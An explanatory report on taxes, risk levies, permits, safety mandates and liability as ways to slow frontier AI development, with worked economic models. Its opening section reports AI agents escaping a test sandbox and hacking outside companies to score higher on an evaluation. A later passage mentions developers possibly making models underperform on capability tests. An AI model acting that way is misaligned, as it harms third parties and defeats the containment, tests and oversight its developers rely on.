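# Taxes and risk levies as a way to slow frontier AI development

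## What taxes and levies on AI development would act on

A government could use taxes and levies to make the most advanced AI work more expensive, and therefore slower, without forbidding any of it. These charges would fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The simplest version is a tax on compute, the computing work that AI chips do. Other versions charge a developer according to how risky its work is, or require it to devote part of its money or compute to safety. The main alternative is a fixed limit, which caps a quantity or bans an activity. No country has yet taxed compute to slow AI.

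### The 2026 call for a way to slow down

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading proponent of faster AI development. Altman later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

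A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, including some from chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The programmer Simon Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company (statement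 reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

The signers work at the companies that set the pace, but they turned to governments because, they argued, no single company or country can slow things down alone. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, which came out in October, supports this argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve AI. A tax would at least apply to every rival in the same country at once.

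The letter does not specify which tools to build. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four options, none of them a tax: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, a restriction on which models may help with AI research, and a ceiling on risk.

### Where a developer's compute goes

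Training a model means running it on a vast amount of text and other data, and adjusting billions of internal numbers slightly at each step to improve its predictions. Every adjustment requires arithmetic, or compute, which engineers measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or hours of chip time. Larger models and more data require more compute, and have tended to produce better models. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) attributes much of the progress in AI so far to growth in compute.

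New ideas matter too, but testing them takes compute. A technique that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and researchers often have to run the large version to find out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's resources, says this is why most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. Running a finished model, for customers or inside the company, is called inference and takes additional compute.

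AI companies' spending on compute is large and growing fast. Compute is Anthropic's biggest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. In the third quarter the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Any tax meant to slow these companies has to be large enough to matter to them when they are already choosing to multiply their spending.

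A tax also has to specify which spending it covers. When people talk about the cost of training, most mean the final training run, which produces the named model. R&D compute includes that run and the work before it, such as experiments at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and whole models that the company never releases. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, puts R&D compute at about ten times the compute for final runs. That ratio is based on one company in one year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs of released models.

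The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with estimates of what the companies' final training runs cost. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024. Total R&D compute spending is therefore somewhere between four and ten times the cost of final runs, with wide error bars. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million; without the Hailuo family, the share drops to about 12 percent. Both Chinese companies are also small, with R&D compute spending of $141 million and $216 million, so OpenAI's figure is the only one of the three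 from a company at the frontier.

These shares measure spending rather than computation. Engineers keep chips busy throughout a final run, but chips sit idle more often during experiments because jobs fail and researchers stop to look at results. Final runs therefore probably make up a larger share of a developer's FLOP than of its spending, so a tax per FLOP would fall on them somewhat more heavily than a tax per dollar.

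The split of compute between R&D and inference varies from year to year. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after using more for R&D in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. According to its prospectus, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

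The choice of tax base matters about as much as the rate. A 10 percent charge on OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 would have cost the company around $50 million, and the same charge on all its R&D compute around $500 million. A tax on every AI chip in the country would be broader still, but much of it would fall on chips that frontier developers don't use, since Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to them.

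### Harm to others, and who bears a tax

The economic case for taxing AI development rests on the idea of an externality, which is a harm that an activity does to people who have no part in the decision. For example, a driver who joins a crowded road at rush hour considers their own lost time but has no reason to consider the delay they cause to everyone behind them. If one more car causes the other drivers $4 worth of delay in total, a $4 toll makes the driver face the full cost of the trip. People with urgent business still drive, while some others leave later or take the bus. This kind of toll is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. It equals the external harm of one more unit of the activity.

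Some externalities of AI can be measured, much like road congestion. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of an Ohio utility that told households to expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. But the harm that motivates calls to slow AI is a possible disaster, and nobody can observe how much each chip-hour adds to its probability. A government that wanted to set a true Pigouvian rate for that risk would have to start with a contested guess.

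How much a tax changes behavior depends on the price elasticity, the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent price rise cuts purchases by about 5 percent. If the elasticity is near zero, buyers pay the higher price and buy almost as much as before.

The incidence of a tax refers to who ends up bearing it, regardless of who pays it to the government. Incidence matters here because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A tax on data center owners might be passed on to developers through higher rents, and to their customers through higher prices. But if the owners absorbed the tax out of their profits, developers' experiments would cost no more than before.

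### Slowing AI, raising money, protecting jobs

People propose AI taxes for quite different reasons, and a tax that suits one of them can be useless for another.

A tax meant to raise revenue works best on something that doesn't shrink when taxed. A tax on profits, or a one-time levy on company stock like the one Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, can raise a lot of money without changing the price of the next experiment. Faivre and Cen would use such money to compensate people whom AI leaves worse off, or to pay for oversight. A tax meant to slow development, by contrast, is supposed to reduce the activity it falls on, so at a given rate it collects less the better it works.

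Protecting jobs is an older aim, familiar from the debate over "robot taxes" and whether tax systems favor machines over workers. Jobs are lost when employers use AI in place of staff, so the natural thing to tax is inference. felipecalerof proposes restricting R&D compute to address catastrophic risk and separately taxing the use of more capable models to address mass unemployment. The tax would apply only if evidence showed that those models were replacing workers. In this view, a flat tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, does little about catastrophic risk, because that risk depends mostly on how capable the models are and much less on how widely people use them.

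A tax on inference would also slow development indirectly, because revenue from customers attracts investment, which pays for R&D. A tax on R&D alone would tend to put more pressure on jobs, at least at first, because it would make serving customers a relatively more attractive use of a developer's chips. Governments could therefore end up taxing different uses of the same data center, inference if they are worried about jobs and R&D if they are worried about disaster.

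From here on, the test is the first aim, whether a measure would slow frontier AI development. The report covers revenue and jobs only where they affect the answer.

### What the developer would pay for, and how it could pay less

A compute tax is a charge per unit of compute, or on spending for it. Either the developer or the cloud company that rents out the chips pays it. A developer can reduce the tax by running fewer experiments and smaller training runs, which is what the government wants. It can also look for methods that get the same result from fewer operations, but such methods are themselves a form of AI progress. A company could also avoid the tax by booking research as inference, splitting itself into several firms that each stay under a threshold, or moving the work abroad, which economists call leakage. To stop companies from booking research as inference, felipecalerof would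 count as R&D any compute that a company controls and whose outputs benefit its R&D in some way.

A risk levy rises with the assessed risk of a developer or model, not just its size, so two companies with the same computing bill could owe very different amounts. The AI Futures Project describes an assessment method that would work for a levy, though it is meant for a cap on risk. Several outside assessors get the same access as an employee, each estimates the risk that the company will run over a coming period, and the government takes a weighted average. A developer could lower its estimated risk by monitoring its AI agents more closely, withdrawing a model that it catches misbehaving, choosing a safer but less efficient design, or developing AI more slowly. It could also pressure the assessors to lower their estimates, and the group expects companies to try this.

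Under a safety-spending mandate, a developer must spend a set share of its money or compute on safety work but pays nothing to the treasury. The developer gives up whatever else it could have done with those resources, and the mandate slows development only if they would otherwise have gone into making models more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at around 5 percent of compute and rising to perhaps 25 percent. The easiest way to comply is to relabel ordinary research as safety research, and the two are hard to tell apart, often because the same project is both. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used the share for ordinary research would then supply all the resources and give its competitors the benefit.

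Fixed limits restrict quantities directly. For example, felipecalerof would cap the R&D compute a company may use in a year and add a rising tax on use just below the cap. The AI Futures Project proposes a stricter limit, under which companies must devote 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Another of its proposals would let only models that finished training at least nine months earlier help with AI research. A developer that complies with a fixed limit owes nothing, but it loses the work it has to give up. It can still get more out of its allowance with more efficient methods, or try to split into several companies, and in felipecalerof's scheme it can earn a higher cap by showing that it can manage faster progress safely. But unless the rules let companies trade allowances, it cannot pay to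 exceed the limit, however much the next experiment is worth to it.

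## Economic theory on taxes versus fixed limits

Under a fixed limit, developers know how much compute they may use, but nobody knows in advance what complying will cost them. With a tax, the price per unit of compute is known, and the uncertainty is about how much developers will keep buying.

The standard way of choosing between taxes and fixed limits comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). It starts with a regulator who knows everything. This regulator can find the point at which one more unit of cuts would cost the industry exactly as much as it would save everyone else, and can get the same outcome by ordering that quantity of cuts or by charging a price equal to that cost. The choice matters because real regulators have to set a rule before they know what cuts will cost, and the rule stays in place until they can revise it.

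### Weitzman's formula, worked through

Suppose a government wants AI developers to cut their compute use, measured in large units. Developers drop their least useful experiments first, so each further unit costs them $2 million more to give up than the one before. Each further unit also spares other people $1 million less harm. The government expects the tenth unit of cuts to cost developers $20 million in lost research and to spare other people $20 million in harm, so ten units is the right target. It can order a cut of ten units or charge developers $20 million for every unit they use.

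Suppose the government has misjudged the developers' costs, which are equally likely to be $2 million a unit higher or $2 million a unit lower than it expected. If they are higher, the cost of giving up a unit reaches $22 million by the tenth. A limit forces developers to give up the tenth unit anyway, but under the tax they stop after nine, because paying the tax is then cheaper than cutting further. Averaged across the whole unit, giving up the tenth would have cost them $21 million and spared others $20.5 million, so society is $0.5 million better off with the tax. If costs are lower, the tax leads developers to cut an eleventh unit, which costs them $19 million and spares others $19.5 million, so society is again $0.5 million better off with the tax.

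The limit does better than the tax if harm rises steeply, for example if the harm per unit changes by $5 million with each unit instead of $1 million. When costs are high, developers under the tax keep the tenth unit, which does $22.5 million of harm and would have cost only $21 million to cut. When costs are low, they cut the eleventh unit, which costs them $19 million and spares others only $17.5 million of harm. In both cases, the limit does better by $1.5 million.

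For the general case, let s² be the variance of the regulator's error about costs (the average squared error), c the slope of marginal cost (how much more each further cut costs than the last), and b the slope of marginal harm (how much more harm each further unit of compute does than the last). If the regulator is wrong about costs by an amount e, developers who face a tax miss the target by e/c units. The gain per unit from missing it starts at e and shrinks by b + c with every unit, so the total gain is e²/c − (b + c)e²/2c², which simplifies to e²(c − b)/2c². Averaging over all possible errors gives Weitzman's result:

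advantage of the tax = s²(c − b) / 2c²

In the example, s² = 4 and c = 2. With b = 1, the formula gives 4 × 1 / 8, or +0.5, so the tax is better. With b = 5, it gives 4 × (−3) / 8, or −1.5, so the limit is better. A larger s² widens the gap between the two instruments but never changes which is better. Uncertainty about the harm itself doesn't affect the comparison, provided it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs, because it affects both instruments equally.

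The formula leaves out politics and administration, which can matter more than the factors it includes. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while other laws often need a supermajority.

### Whether the harm from AI jumps or climbs

One of Weitzman's examples of steep harm is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the government only offered a price for flights, it might get too few, and the rescue would fail. felipecalerof uses the same reasoning to choose a cap for catastrophic risk and a tax for unemployment. Catastrophic misuse and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, either cause a disaster or don't, while unemployment should grow more gradually with the amount of AI in use.

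The argument for a cap works only if somebody knows where the jump in harm is. Suppose AI becomes able to cause a $1 trillion disaster once a developer uses more than a certain amount of compute, and the regulator thinks that amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units. Each unit in that range then adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, or $10 billion of expected harm. Although the actual harm jumps at a single point, the expected marginal harm is constant across the range, so b is zero and the formula favors the tax.

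If new evidence narrows the range to between 148 and 152 units, each unit in that range adds $250 billion of expected harm and each unit below it adds none. A limit of 148 is then clearly better than a tax. A sudden harm therefore favors a limit only to the extent that the regulator knows roughly where the harm starts. Nobody knows that for AI, and the starting point would keep moving as methods became more efficient.

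This calculation doesn't settle the matter in favor of a tax, because it treats a certain loss of $10 billion as no worse than a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion. A society that would pay extra to avoid the larger loss has a reason to stay well below the range. The right tax rate also depends on a guess about the size of the disaster, so if the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the rate should be ten times higher. The right limit depends on that guess too, since, as Weitzman stresses, setting the right quantity takes the same information as setting the right price.

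Other parts of his analysis tend to favor limits for frontier AI. Errors in estimating cost and harm may be correlated. If a research breakthrough makes compute more productive, each unit becomes more costly to give up and probably more dangerous, and a tax lets developers use more compute just then. In the example with b = 1, even a weak link of this kind eliminates the tax's advantage. It is enough if harm turns out $0.5 million a unit higher whenever costs turn out $2 million higher, and lower by the same amount when costs are $2 million lower.

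A tax also does better when there are many different firms, because the firms that can cut most cheaply cut the most, while a regulator who sets a separate limit for each firm can't tell which ones those are. Under Weitzman's formula for several producers, the example with steep harm moves from −1.5 to about +0.4 if there are four developers whose costs vary independently, so the tax wins. If their costs have a correlation of 0.8, the result is −1.1, which still favors limits. Frontier developers are few and use similar chips for similar work, so the second figure is probably more realistic.

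The slope of marginal cost, c, also matters, and nobody knows it for AI either. If it is nearly flat, a small error in the tax rate causes a huge change in quantity. Lowering c from 2 to 0.5 raises the tax's disadvantage in the steep example from 1.5 to 36. Fixed limits carry no matching danger, and Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can. But if developers hardly respond to prices, c is very large, and a tax and a limit designed for the same target lead to nearly the same quantity. A government can then choose between them on grounds such as ease of enforcement.

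*Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that when several governments act, each does best by applying the same test to its own two slopes, as long as the uncertainties in different places are independent. That condition is doubtful for AI, because one technical advance can change costs everywhere.

### Combining a price with a limit

Weitzman compared a single fixed price with a single fixed quantity because both are simple and familiar, and he acknowledged that there was no deeper reason to consider only those two. A government could, for example, cap compute but sell extra allowances at a high fixed price. Developers would stay under the cap as long as that cost them less than buying allowances, and beyond that point the allowance price would work as a tax. Or the government could raise the tax rate as use grows, so that the rate at each level of use matches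 the harm at that level. felipecalerof's plan for a rising tax below a hard cap is similar.

The table applies these ideas to the example above. The figures are average gains over a plain limit, in millions of dollars.

| Instrument | Harm rises slowly (b = 1) | Harm rises steeply (b = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 0 | 0 |
| Flat tax of $20 million a unit | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| Limit with a price ceiling of $21 million | +0.31 | +0.06 |
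| Tax that follows the harm | +0.67 | +0.29 |

Both combinations beat the limit even when harm rises steeply with compute use. The tax that follows the harm does best because developers pay for the true harm at every level of use, but the regulator has to know the whole harm curve to set it. A price ceiling requires less knowledge, but it lets AI developers exceed the cap by paying the ceiling price. They would do this when they value compute most, which may be just when a dangerous training run becomes possible.

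Tradable permits are another hybrid. The government fixes the total and lets companies trade shares of it, so the companies that can cut most cheaply make the cuts, as they would under a tax. Weitzman noted that trading only determines who makes the cuts, and the government still has to decide whether to control the total by price or by quantity.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes permits of this kind for compute. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute available for them in each period. Independent evaluations would then set a multiplier for each developer. A run of 100 units would need 80 permits at a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 at a multiplier of 1.5, so developers could save money by improving their safeguards. Random audits and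 rising penalties would enforce the system. Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, and that developers might split up their work to stay below the thresholds.

felipecalerof thinks permits suit AI less well than they suit carbon, for a related reason. A ton of carbon does the same damage wherever a company emits it, but an operation spent on frontier research is not interchangeable with one spent at an ordinary startup. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* makes a similar point in general terms: when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones, even if the exchange rates between the goods reflect their expected benefits. The worry for AI is easy to see. If the main danger comes from the most capable single model, permits will tend to flow to the developer who is building it, because that developer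 can pay the most for them. The total stays under the cap while the largest run gets larger.

Letting companies save permits for later could make this worse, since a developer could use several years' worth on one run. Even for pollution, economists disagree about whether this flexibility helps. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, find that if companies can trade permits across time, a government that keeps updating the quantity can reach the ideal outcome in every period, because companies expect the update and adjust today's permit price to it. A tax that stays fixed between updates can't achieve this. Weitzman, in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, assumes that companies know their future costs two full periods before regulators do, and finds that either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always beats permits that companies can save or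 borrow. Weitzman's assumptions seem closer to the situation in AI, since frontier developers probably know more about their future costs than any regulator does.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, January 2026) proposes the most detailed permit scheme for AI so far, but the scheme isn't designed to slow development. Bornstein and Bedi want to make AI more efficient so that it pollutes less and smaller companies can compete. Their scheme covers only inference and leaves out training, because they think a cap on all development would be harsh and would damage research.

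Each company would receive free allowances in proportion to the computing it already does, multiplied by a benchmark for energy used per operation. It could sell or save any allowances it didn't need. In the model, a company weighs better performance against the cost of each operation, and the allowance price adds to that cost. With the performance parameter set to 1 and an allowance price equal to the original cost per operation, the company would use about 29 percent less compute for inference.

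The scheme has several problems as a way to slow development. A company that does more computing receives more allowances, so the total is not really fixed. Research chips need no allowances, which makes research cheaper relative to other uses of hardware. Bornstein and Bedi also hope for more companies like the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose efficient methods let it match frontier models at a fraction of the cost.

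### A uniform tax can slow the wrong uses

Weitzman's regulator deals with one activity, but AI has many uses, and some are much more dangerous than others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power. A disaster becomes less likely with each year that passes without one, so waiting to switch has value.

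In this model, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. The main example assumes a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, on average after 20 years, and that half the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the potential damage is greater, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits are far in the future. Unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they count only part of the damage.

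A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that companies in the sector ignore, would fix this. But the right rate is extremely sensitive to assumptions. Suppose companies ignore annual damage worth twice their sector's output. With the other numbers from the example, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives a starting tax of about 71 percent of output at the lower growth rate and 500 percent at the higher one.

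Another problem with a single tax for all sectors is that it delays everyone but leaves the order of adoption unchanged, which depends on the damage that companies themselves expect to suffer. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. Such a sector would adopt early with or without the tax. They therefore consider banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date, by which time people know more about the risk. Such a ban can improve on no policy, and combining it with a uniform tax works better than either alone.

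In this model of AI use, the technology improves at the same rate whatever the government does, and people learn about its dangers at the same rate whether or not they use it. If early use taught people about the dangers, more early use could be justified. Still, the problem with uniform taxes applies to taxes on compute. A flat charge per chip-hour falls equally on a translation model and on a system that can design pathogens, and the more profitable project survives it, regardless of which is more dangerous.

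### When developers expect less harm than the government does

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator who doesn't know what the developer believes, whereas Weitzman's regulator doesn't know the industry's costs. A single developer has built an AI system and can release it to everyone or test it first on a limited group of users. Testing may reveal how harmful the system is, and the harm to others grows with the number of users. The developer is at least as optimistic as the rest of society.

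If everyone agreed about the risk, the government could charge the developer for whatever harm occurred, and the developer would then test and release exactly as much as it should. This no longer works if the developer thinks harm is less likely than the government does. Suppose a system will earn $500 million and might do $10 billion of harm. A government that puts the chance of harm at 10 percent expects $1 billion of harm and wants the developer to hold back. The developer will still go ahead if it puts the chance at 1 percent, because it then expects to pay only $100 million. This problem arises even if the developer could pay for the full harm, which is doubtful because of limited liability.

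Charging in advance, based on the government's own estimate, comes closer. But the rate has to correct for the developer's optimism, including about what testing will show, and a developer asked to report its beliefs has a reason to feign pessimism to get a lower rate. With a single per-user tax rate, the best the government can do is set it for the average developer, so some developers will test on too many people and others on too few.

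A limit avoids the problem because the regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe. In the first period the regulator caps the number of test users, and in the second it approves or forbids general release based on the results. Even the least optimistic developer in the model wants at least as many test users as the cap allows, so all developers end up at the cap whatever they believe.

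This result strongly favors limits, but it depends partly on how Guerreiro and colleagues measure outcomes. They judge outcomes by the government's beliefs, so a government that is wrong about the risk will enforce the wrong limit, which will still count as ideal in their model. They accept that charging for actual harm works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree. An earlier version of their paper instead found that approval or compulsory testing was not enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome.

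The 2026 paper rules out only taxes with a constant rate per user. Other taxes could work just like the limit, such as one that took all of a developer's revenue once the developer exceeded the approved number of users.

### Whether more expensive compute makes a race safer

A tax that slows every developer equally could still make AI more dangerous if developers cut safety work first. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models rival developers that buy compute at the same price and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance, and a disaster harms everyone.

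The effect of a higher compute price depends on three parameters, β, α and θ. A 1 percent increase in the compute used for performance raises performance by β percent, and a 1 percent increase in the compute used for safety raises safety by α percent. Safety also becomes harder as models improve, so a 1 percent rise in performance lowers safety by θ percent. If developers are identical, more expensive compute raises the chance of a safe outcome if and only if θ > α/β.

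For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a tax leads every developer to halve its compute for both performance and safety. Performance falls by about 29 percent. The cut in safety compute raises the risk of disaster, while the weaker models lower it. If θ is 2, the benefit of weaker models is larger, and the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster improve by 41 percent, which would raise an 80 percent chance of safety (odds of 4 to 1) to 85 percent. If θ is 0.5, the harm from less safety compute is larger, and the same 80 percent chance falls to 77 percent.

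In this model, a compute tax improves safety when safety gets harder quickly as models advance, as many supporters of a slowdown believe it does. There is little evidence on the actual values. Jensen and colleagues cite a few benchmarks on which safety improved with compute roughly as they assume, but θ is a guess. They checked their results numerically over a range of cases but did not prove them. Developers in the model can't enter or leave the race. The model also has no passage of time, so it leaves out the main benefit people expect from a slowdown, more time to prepare.

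The result also requires the price to rise for everyone. When one developer pays somewhat less than its rival, safety can fall because the rival cuts corners on safety to keep up. A cost advantage reliably improves safety only when it is so large that the leader no longer needs to race. A tax that applies to only some frontier developers could therefore reduce safety even if it reduces total compute.

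quevivasbien, in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the model's creators, is lukewarm about changing prices alone. It suggests that taxes or subsidies that depend on what a developer does, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

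## Charging developers for the risk they create

Unlike a flat compute tax, a risk levy charges dangerous projects more than safe ones, so somebody has to put a number on the danger. (Sebastian Mallaby's "risk tax", despite its name, follows a company's spending and not its risk.)

### From expected harm to a rate

A regulator estimates how much a project adds to the probability of a catastrophe, multiplies that by what the catastrophe would cost, and charges the developer the result. For example, if a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and a $1 billion training run adds 1 in 100,000 to its probability, the developer would be charged $1 billion, which would double the cost of the run.

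| Probability the run adds | Expected harm, and so the levy | Levy as a share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $1 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 1,000% |
| 1 in 100 | $1 trillion | 100,000% |

If the risk is one in a million, a developer that can afford the training run can also afford the levy, and will probably go ahead. If the risk is one in ten thousand, the levy stops any project from which the developer expects to earn less than $11 billion.

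People who have thought hard about AI disagree about its risk by more than the difference between those two rows. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Suppose a hundred large training runs contribute equally to a total risk of 5 percent. Each adds a risk of one in 2,000 and would be charged $50 billion. A skeptic who puts the total risk at one in 10,000 could apply the same formula just as correctly and charge each run $100 million, which is 500 times less.

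The cost of the catastrophe is just as open to argument. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, which raises the levy for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction from $100 million to $3.4 billion.

### How much to spend against the risk

Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. At the value usually placed on a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

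In the main version of the model, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best share of GDP to spend is then 15.8 percent a year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only people alive now. If the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the best share falls to zero. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or the spending hardly reduced it.

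In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach an estimate of similar size using a different method. They find that even if the risk is around 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid it. However, this estimate is for eliminating the risk completely, and no one currently offers a way to do that.

These results support spending far more on safety, but they don't give the rate for a levy. Jones's answer depends on how well safety research works. If it achieved nothing, the right amount to spend on it would be zero, but the levy on a dangerous training run would not change, because the levy protects people by stopping the run. The amounts are also far apart, since 15.8 percent of US GDP is more than $4 trillion a year and Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was under $10 billion. Jones ends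 by asking, without answering, whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money to fund safety research.

### Why the leader adds more risk than a follower

The risk from a given amount of compute probably depends on who uses it, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it. The first company to build a model with a dangerous new ability exposes the world to it, shows rivals that it is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. A company that trains a similar model six months later adds less risk. If the leader's run adds a risk of one in 100,000 and the follower's adds one in a million, the leader owes $1 billion and the follower $100 million for the same number of FLOP, so any flat rate per FLOP charges the leader too little or the follower too much.

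A levy could instead be based on capability, measured against the best existing model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a slowdown with two sources of danger. "Step hazard" comes from training a model stronger than any before it and depends on how far the frontier moves. "State hazard" comes from operating a model of a given capability and builds up month by month. A levy could likewise combine a one-time charge for each advance of the frontier with a monthly charge on everyone who operates a model above some capability level. A company that follows the frontier without advancing it would pay only the monthly charge. It needs to pay something because, if careless, it could still cause a disaster with last year's best model, even if the leading company had handled a similar model safely.

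Under such a levy, the second developer pays less than the first, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. This would slow the frontier, as intended. But the regulator has to know how capable the most advanced models are, including those that companies use only internally. The AI Futures Project thinks companies might deliberately make their models underperform on capability tests, but that auditors could probably detect this.

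A levy charged in advance could also account for the pressure a leading developer puts on its rivals to move faster, which courts can't easily do. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI rushes to stay ahead, and the system OpenAI releases causes harm. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI reaches the same conclusion about the first lab in any such race. A levy doesn't require proof of who caused the harm, but the regulator still has to guess how much faster the rivals will go.

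### Liability, and companies that cannot pay

Liability charges developers after the harm, so nobody has to price ordinary risks beforehand. Developers who expect to pay damages have a reason to take care. Weil, a law professor, prefers liability to a tax because AI's risks are hard to see in advance but its harms are easier to trace. Carbon is the opposite case, since economists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

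Liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company is worth $50 billion and its model has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so it expects to lose only $500 million, and has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the possible damage grows to $100 trillion, the company's expected loss is still $500 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that it has no further reason to care how much worse the disaster could get.

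Which developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the bill. Nobody could pay for a $100 trillion catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a bill of $20 billion and the companies' finances in mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much, OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed more money from investors, and start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not pay. Anthropic has since grown so much that $20 billion is less than two quarters of its revenue.

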